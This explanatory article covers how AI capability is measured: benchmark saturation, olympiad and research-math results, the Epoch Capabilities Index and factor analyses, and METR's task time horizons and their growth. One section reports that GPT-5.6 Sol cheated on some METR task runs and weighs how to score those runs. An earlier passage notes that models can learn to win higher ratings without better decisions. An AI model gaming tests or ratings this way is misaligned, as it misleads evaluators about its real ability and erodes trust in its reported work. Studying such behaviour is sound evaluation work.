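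A more recent case shows that a drop in score means little by itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. It solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Since human mathematicians had not solved these problems either, the low score is not evidence that the earlier one overstated the model's ability. A fairer test would use new questions about as hard as those in FrontierMath Tier 4.

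### New questions and outside judges

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to this, with six new problems every year. In 2024, Google's systems solved four of them, and in 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and the companies had a time limit for submitting solutions, which the olympiad's organisers graded. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

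Reports of four more perfect scores that month deserve less weight. An investor gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude graded the answers.

The 2025 result was weaker evidence of growing ability than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. A full score in 2026 is more informative because it requires solving every problem, including the hardest, although difficulty varies from year to year. Because the problems are new, systems can't have memorised the answers, but they may have practised heavily on the decades of olympiad problems available.

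Research mathematics offers less material for that kind of practice. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own unpublished work. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI believed an unreleased model had solved at least five or six. However, its staff had worked with the model, and mathematicians soon found a possible gap in one of the proofs.

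In June, mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade AI proofs on another research-level test. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard journals use to accept a paper with small revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports a result well short of an olympiad gold. According to the magazine, the models were good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques on new problems. This is real mathematical work, though it relies heavily on what others have written.

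Hidden test sets protect against memorisation with less work than a new contest every year. The few hidden sets in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were about as saturated as the public ones, which is slight evidence that memorised questions are not the main reason models beat benchmarks.

### Do models that master a test stay reliable on it?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues tested the critics' claim that high scores are fragile. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, running each question in 24 versions that changed such things as the wording, the worked examples or stray characters in the prompt. Performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

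Accuracy and consistency are bound to be linked to some extent, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. But the models were much more consistent than their accuracy alone would suggest. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, models scored between 95% and 97% and gave consistent answers to between 81% and 94% of the questions. A model with an independent 96% chance of getting each version right would get all 24 versions right for only about 38% of the questions.

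The result is evidence against the idea that high scores are inherently brittle, but weaker evidence against contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer may well recognise the question after light rewording. The experiment also did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude. The score is not a complete guide to reliability either. Two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss differed by one point on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

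*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses the question using transcripts, the full records of how models solved their tasks. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They counted a task as easy if the three best models from one half-year had all solved it, and as hard otherwise. They then gave a judge model only transcripts of easy tasks that had ended in a correct answer. The judge compared newer models' transcripts with those of older models whose ability was known, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on the hard tasks.

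Across 16 models, these predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, on a scale that allows for the difficulty of each task. Guessing that each newer model would match the average of the older ones gave an error of 1.37, which is 5.3 times as large. But that guess was a weak baseline because newer models tend to be better, and a guess that allowed for the usual improvement might have had a much smaller error. Predictions based on simple features such as length did not beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall, so the judge was probably responding to more than surface style.

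Judges learned something about how models would do on hard tasks by reading transcripts of them solving easy ones, most clearly in coding and cybersecurity. They should have learned little if the models had solved the easy tasks purely by recalling answers. In mathematics and science the method was unreliable, and it did no better than the simple guess in four of ten comparisons. Its worst failure came in early 2025, when judges badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models. The study cannot show that the ability carries over to different work, because the hard tasks came from the same fields as the easy ones.

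### How much of the record survives?

Small gains near the top of a flawed test are weak evidence that ability has grown. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. That gain equals 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 that the engineers found faulty, so all of it could have come from models that had memorized or guessed what the faulty tests required.

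The large gains hold up much better, even under harsh assumptions. If the best model on SWE-bench Pro passed all 249 broken tasks undeservedly, it must still have passed 338 of the 482 others, or 70%. If the early model that scored 23.3% passed only sound tasks, it passed 35% of them. The success rate on sound tasks would then have doubled in eight months. This calculation assumes that the tasks the filter did not flag are sound, and it ignores contamination, which OpenAI found to be rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified.

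The same reasoning applies to FrontierMath Tier 4. The best model at launch solved two or three problems. Even if it had also deserved credit for all 12 that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have solved at most 15 of the 43 that remain, or about 35%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Corrections do not remove the doubt that OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark raises. However, the olympiad results come from other companies' models on problems that nobody had seen, which makes it unlikely that leaked questions account for most of the progress in mathematics.

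The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence of greater ability. The selection effect might explain 20 points of the rise, and search tools some more. Some of the questions may also have reached the models' training data, since outside researchers have been able to obtain and correct them. But wrong official answers have been holding scores down. A substantial gain in ability is still the most likely explanation for most of the rise, though the size of that gain is much less certain than the difference between the two scores suggests.

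## Do gains across many tests come from one general ability?

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but mastering this hard test gave it no general ability. It won by searching several moves ahead, trying each legal move, each reply, and so on. It scored the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its own best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta search saved much of the work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program found a reply that made the move worse than one it had already examined.

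According to slides from the engineering conference Hot Chips, Deep Blue used 30 computers with 16 special chess chips each, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. People designed its evaluation function, which scores positions. They aimed to include every rule for judging positions found in chess books, such as the rule that a king with no pawns in front of it is in danger. They also added rules to cover the known weaknesses of chess programs.

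In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage, which says that programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence" and might turn down a game because they were bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Hofstadter regarded chess as a creative activity, like composing music, so it made sense to think that a machine would need broad abilities to excel at it.

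Davis, a computer scientist, wrote his review after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won. He points out that Deep Blue could only produce the next move. It could not explain what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the value of abstraction, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the program's weaknesses. Kasparov's victory no longer supported that point after Deep Blue won in 1997, but Davis had already allowed that a faster program might win at chess without being able to abstract.

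### Why do beaten tests lose their prestige?

Hofstadter responded to Deep Blue by saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," according to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 *New York Times* report carried in The Spokesman-Review. People who study AI call this kind of reaction the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In the same report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

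A rival explanation is that people misjudge which tasks are hard. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Lanier makes a similar point in *Why the Deep Blues?*, arguing that chess fascinates people because they are bad at it, whereas they don't hold tournaments in understanding sentences, which they find easy.

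The AI effect implies that the beaten test was a good one and people moved the standard, whereas Moravec's explanation implies that the test never measured what people thought, and that the machine's success exposed the mistake. Moravec's explanation fits Deep Blue better, because the program could only play chess. The computer scientist Herbert Simon, however, said that Deep Blue did think, since it could recognise and discard useless lines. A language model's exam results are harder to dismiss, because the same model can also write software and prove theorems. Moravec's paradox is also an unreliable guide to what will stay hard for machines. Language models have since become good at understanding sentences, which was Lanier's example of something much harder than chess.

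### One trained model for every test

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not use hand-written chess strategy. It started with only the rules of a game and played against itself, training a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. This learning method was fairly general, and it produced very strong programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each program was narrow, and the one trained on chess could not play Go.

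The same language model takes the physics exam, repairs the software and plays the ARC-AGI games, so the objection that a machine was built for a single test no longer applies. But developers may have trained the model separately for many kinds of test, and its skills may only share a network rather than come from one general ability.

Models acquire their breadth mainly in two steps. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection. Knowing some chemistry helps the network predict a chemistry textbook, and knowing some programming helps it predict code, so this one goal rewards many kinds of knowledge. Greg Burnham notes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that this training, on text nobody had selected very carefully, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

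The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives the two correct ones a mark of 1 and the other six a mark of 0. In a simple version, each attempt's weight in training is its mark minus the group's average mark. With an average of 0.25, the correct solutions get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct solutions more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

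This works best on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can verify quickly. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code, millions of times at little cost. It is much harder to train a model on judgement tasks, whose results people can assess only slowly or by expert opinion. The chemist's choice of compounds would receive a single grade, after eight months, and nobody would know whether another choice would have done better. Developers can ask people or another AI model to rate such decisions, but people are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get higher ratings without making better decisions.

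Reinforcement learning may therefore improve mathematics and code more than other work. Benchmarks have the same bias because their makers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. If training and testing both concentrate on such tasks, the benchmark record will make a model's ability look more general than it is. Some habits a model learns from mathematics, such as checking its steps or abandoning a failed approach, could still help with tasks that require judgement.

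### How a capability index combines tests

Researchers compare the scores of many models on many tests to find out whether the tests measure something in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. It uses 41 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

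Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point.

Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 140, the exponent for ARC-AGI depends on $0.21 \times (140-145.4) \approx -1.13$, which gives an expected score of $1/(1+e^{1.13})$, or about 24%. The same calculation gives the other scores:

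| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula also works in reverse, converting a test score into a score on the index. A model that has taken only WeirdML and scored 39% would get about 140 on the index, and a model that has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72% would get about 150, even though the two have no test in common.

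Epoch estimates the difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities by looking for values that fit all the scores. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index gives each model a single number, on the assumption that this is enough to predict its scores. If the models that were best at mathematics were often the worst at code, the predictions would be far off. Burnham reports that the predictions match the real scores very well.

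### The evidence for one dominant factor

Other studies do not assume a single ability but test whether the scores look as though there is one. Factor analysis, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If $K$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component captures a share of

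$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

For five unrelated tests, the share is 20%. With a correlation of 0.71 between each pair, it is 77%.

Studies repeatedly find a large first factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attribute 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also finds 75%, using eight tests in Danish. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds 90%, but from only 19 models and five well-known tests. In Burnham's analysis, which included tests of video understanding and computer use, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. These percentages are hard to compare because a small set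 of similar tests tends to give a higher one.

Much of the agreement between tests could arise because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two tests will correlate if the models span several years, much as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. Krakauer checked this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, so a model that scores above the trend on one test usually does so on the others. This adjustment does not remove differences in size or training budget between models of the same age.

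Models that rank high on tests in one field also tend to rank high on tests in other fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation between models' rankings of 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If each field required an unrelated ability, the second figure should be much lower. Epoch warns that some of these correlations are based on few models and that a wide range of release dates inflates them.

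Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. But these factors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, so a general factor could account for part of all three. A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests require, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one factor and three partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover the full range of abilities.

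### What does the second factor capture?

In Burnham's analysis, a second component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Relative to their general level, models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and completing simulated office work, and poorly at visual tests and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

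Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code. If training in one field improved all the others equally, that focus would not have produced such uneven results. The pattern suggests that ability transfers only partly between fields, though Burnham considers it weak evidence.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a general factor, along with smaller patterns that the factor doesn't explain. Scores on mathematics questions from different tests are more closely correlated than the general factor predicts. After controlling for the general factor, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are negatively related to scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions that invite popular misconceptions.

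Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that the general factor hides specialised abilities that trade off against each other. After he removed it from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one test must then be below it on others. For five tests with similar remaining variation, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found, so the negative average is no evidence of a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. Graduate science questions still correlated positively with competition mathematics, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

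The "fall" in Krakauer's title is in the share of variation that the general factor explains on four tests, from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models from late 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from four models, too few to establish a decline, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

### Shared ability or shared investment?

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

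A made-up example shows how separate abilities could look like one general ability. Four companies train models in ten unrelated fields. The first spends $1 million on each field, the second $2 million, the third $3 million and the fourth $4 million. If scores rise with spending, the fourth company's model will be the best in all ten fields and the first company's the worst. A single factor will then explain nearly all the variation in scores, even though training in one field never helped in another. Based on that factor, we would expect the fourth company's model to also score highest in an eleventh field where no company had trained, but it might do no better than the first company's.

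Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Human test scores also share a general factor. According to Krakauer, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that this factor could arise without any single general ability, if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. But the factor in human scores also predicts results outside the tests, including performance at work. Another similar benchmark could not provide that kind of evidence for AI.

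The early success of training on general text and the strong correlations between performance in different fields favour Burnham's deep world. As evidence for the contingent world, he points to the large sums that developers spend on reinforcement-learning tasks for particular industries, which they would hardly need if general ability were enough. But he adds that such training might also transfer well to other tasks. The most plausible reading is a mixture of the two worlds, in which training on text gives models a broad base and later training improves their performance in some fields much more than in others.

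Burnham suggests checking whether the general component still predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data. But outsiders do not know what the models have trained on, so they cannot tell what would be unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of famous examples would exaggerate how poorly ability transfers.

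In the deep world, better results in mathematics would be a reason to expect better planning in a chemistry laboratory. In the contingent world, models could still improve in almost every field, but developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. Burnham sees no limit in principle to this approach and expects it to continue as long as investment does.

The existing factor studies provide little evidence about long projects, because most of their tests are short and checkable. Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of the weight in Burnham's general component, and most of them consist of self-contained questions or coding tasks. The tests of simulated office work and computer use are not among the twelve, but they have some of the largest weights in the second component. If that pattern is real, general capability predicts a model's performance less well on the work that most resembles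 a job.

### Do the units of a capability scale mean anything?

Even if one ability underlies the scores, it may be impossible to measure how much of it a model has gained. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (August 2026) argues that scales of AI capability lack meaningful intervals. Lewis accepts that the ECI puts models in a sensible order, but doubts whether a rise from 130 to 140 represents as much progress as one from 150 to 160.

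The scores alone cannot settle this. Take four models with ECI scores of 130, 140, 150 and 160, and give each a new score,

$$K = 2^{(C-130)/10}.$$

Four models that score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on Epoch's scale $C$ would score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a new scale $K$, where $C = 130 + 10\log_2 K$. Substituting this expression for $C$ in Epoch's formula leaves every model's expected score on every benchmark unchanged. Both scales therefore fit the data equally well, even though steady progress on $C$ is exponential growth on $K$.

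Epoch gets a definite scale by assuming that all benchmarks have the same logistic curve, differing only in position and slope. This implies, for example, that going from 50% to 80% on a benchmark takes about as much extra capability as going from 80% to 94% on the same benchmark. Lewis doubts that this holds for such different tests. He argues that without the assumption, the data can rank the models but not show how far apart they are.

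Lewis's other objection is that models and benchmarks develop together, because people design tests to tell current models apart. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Around the same time, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the new tests, though he calls this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch found similar accelerations in a group of mathematics tests and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis suspects that the first two share the same distortion.

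Lewis argues that time horizons have the same problem. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but he says that doubling the time horizon does not mean doubling the capability. He puts the 50% time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case an exponential rise in time horizons could reflect a steady rise in ability.

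This argument has limits. Lewis puts the correlation between the index and the models' rank order at about 0.97, so the broad upward trend does not depend on the size of the units. He also points out that early thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree, and that scientists eventually solved the problem by improving their theories and instruments together. AI measurement might develop in the same way, although he expects it to be harder.

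Some forecasts do not need equal units either. To predict when a model could finish the chemist's project, a forecaster could look at the kinds of projects that models at each level have already finished. Lewis's argument is a stronger objection to claims that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that another 20 points on the index will bring as large a change as the last 20. Those claims need evidence from outside the index. Lewis thinks economic measures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, are the least bad option.

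### How much does uneven ability count against a general one?

A single scale that works for AI models may not work for people. Lewis notes that the general factor among humans correlates poorly with the one among language models. As a result, models outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tasks make a single scale of difficulty misleading, and replaces it with four separate abilities.

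Someone who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly follow the pictures in a furniture manual, yet even the best models got most answers wrong on Epoch's furniture test. A model with "PhD level" exam results may therefore lack ordinary skills that people with PhDs have.

Lewis replies that human ability is just as uneven from another point of view. A bat studying people would rate their eyesight highly and their biosonar very poorly. This is a fair objection to defining general ability by human abilities, but it does not help the chemist, whose laboratory was designed around what people can do.

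A more practical reply is that the gaps tend to narrow, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 and the robot test RoboDojo. But those gains came after researchers had published a test and given developers a target, so they could come from separate training for each skill as well as from one general ability. If separate training explains them, developers would have to train models specifically to choose between research directions whose results arrive months later. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to that because each choice takes so long to grade.

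## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured, and how fast is it growing?

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show progress over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR solved this by combining several sets of tasks and measuring them all by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

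### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and most of the others take between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster.

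METR first times people on the tasks. It recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

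Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks the results. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

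$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task with human time $t$, and the values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that best fit the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is $h$, and the slope $\beta$ determines how sharply $p$ falls each time the task length doubles.

In GPT-5's first results, for example, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. For $p$ to be 80%, $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must be about 1.386. Since $\log_2(137/25) \approx 2.454$, the slope $\beta$ is $1.386/2.454 \approx 0.565$. For an eight-hour task, $\log_2(137/480) \approx -1.81$, and multiplying by the slope gives −1.02, or a success rate of about 26%. The same curve gives 66% for a one-hour task.

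Models tend to solve some tasks of a given length nearly every time and others almost never, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If each run were an independent draw from a curve like METR's, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Running a model again therefore helps less than "50%" suggests.

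### The series since GPT-4

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures in round numbers. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), which repeats METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
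| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours or more |

METR has changed its tasks and calculations several times, so a doubling time makes sense only with a date and version. The 2025 paper fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of models released since 2019. The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), though progress in 2024 looked faster.

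In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the first version. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less, which slightly lowers the estimated growth rate. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress.

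On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new set of longer tasks called TH2. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended.

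| Version | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
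| November 2026 update | – | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The three rows for Time Horizon 1.1 use the same measurements and differ only in when the trend line starts. Starting it in 2024 instead of 2019 gives nearly five times as much growth per year. This is consistent with a real acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but a shorter period also includes fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result has more influence. Since the correction, most estimates of the doubling time have been near four months.

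### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts only 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Because there was so little evidence at the top of the scale, the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

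Opus 4.6 came out only two months after GPT-5.2, and METR estimated its horizon to be twice as long. Lee points out that the interval around that estimate is too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was high by chance.

The same shortage affects trend lines. METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable and leaves models with such estimates out of its fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software industry that extrapolates the horizons, does the same. This keeps bad measurements out of the trend, but it also means that the trend cannot be checked against the most capable models.

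Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but timing people on them takes many hours. The human attempts in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. Timing three people on each of just five month-long tasks, at 167 working hours a month, would take about as long. METR has increasingly relied on estimates instead. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the human time for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. For Time Horizon 1.1, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra notes that METR had to guess most often for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

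### How should METR score a model that cheats?

METR estimated the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can finish at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures can be justified because the model did not do the work, but it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that nobody could use. Leaving them out avoids both problems only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved, and a model would plausibly cheat more when it is stuck.

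The two higher figures, 71 and 270 hours, are also weak because they come from extending the fitted curve far past the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, which take people about 30 hours. They are best read as a sign that the model was too capable for the test to measure well. METR did not regard its figures for this model as robust.

### Is the 80% horizon a better guide?

Someone who wants to hand a job to an AI will care more about the length of task it can finish 80% of the time than 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, discussed below, also notes this gap.

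The 80% figures for individual models can mislead, however. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, barely more than GPT-5's 25. It looked as though Opus 4.5 was better than GPT-5 at long tasks but no more reliable at short ones.

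The shape of the fitted curve may explain part of this. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.405, much flatter than GPT-5's 0.565. On a five-minute task, the fitted curves predict a success rate of 91% for Opus 4.5 and 94% for GPT-5. By these curves, the newer model would be worse on every task shorter than about 20 minutes, which is hard to believe.

METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. When a model starts to solve more very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything.

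One remedy is to give every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a shared slope usually predicts results on tasks left out of the fit better than separate slopes do. But a shared slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so plotting both adds no information about progress.

### Errors in the human times

METR's scale depends on whose working time is measured. In one check by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix real problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours for someone who already knew the code. This range is only a rough guide because the check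 used few problems.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. He thinks that because of this and the artificial tasks, we can learn almost nothing about mass automation from the measure.

How much harm such errors do depends on whether they vary with the length of the task. Suppose METR's people were all twice as slow as typical professionals. Every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but because

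$$\log_2(2h) = 1 + \log_2 h,$$

every point on the logarithmic chart would move up by the same amount. The doubling time would not change. If METR's people were slow only on short tasks, the distance between short and long tasks would shrink, and progress would look slower than it was.

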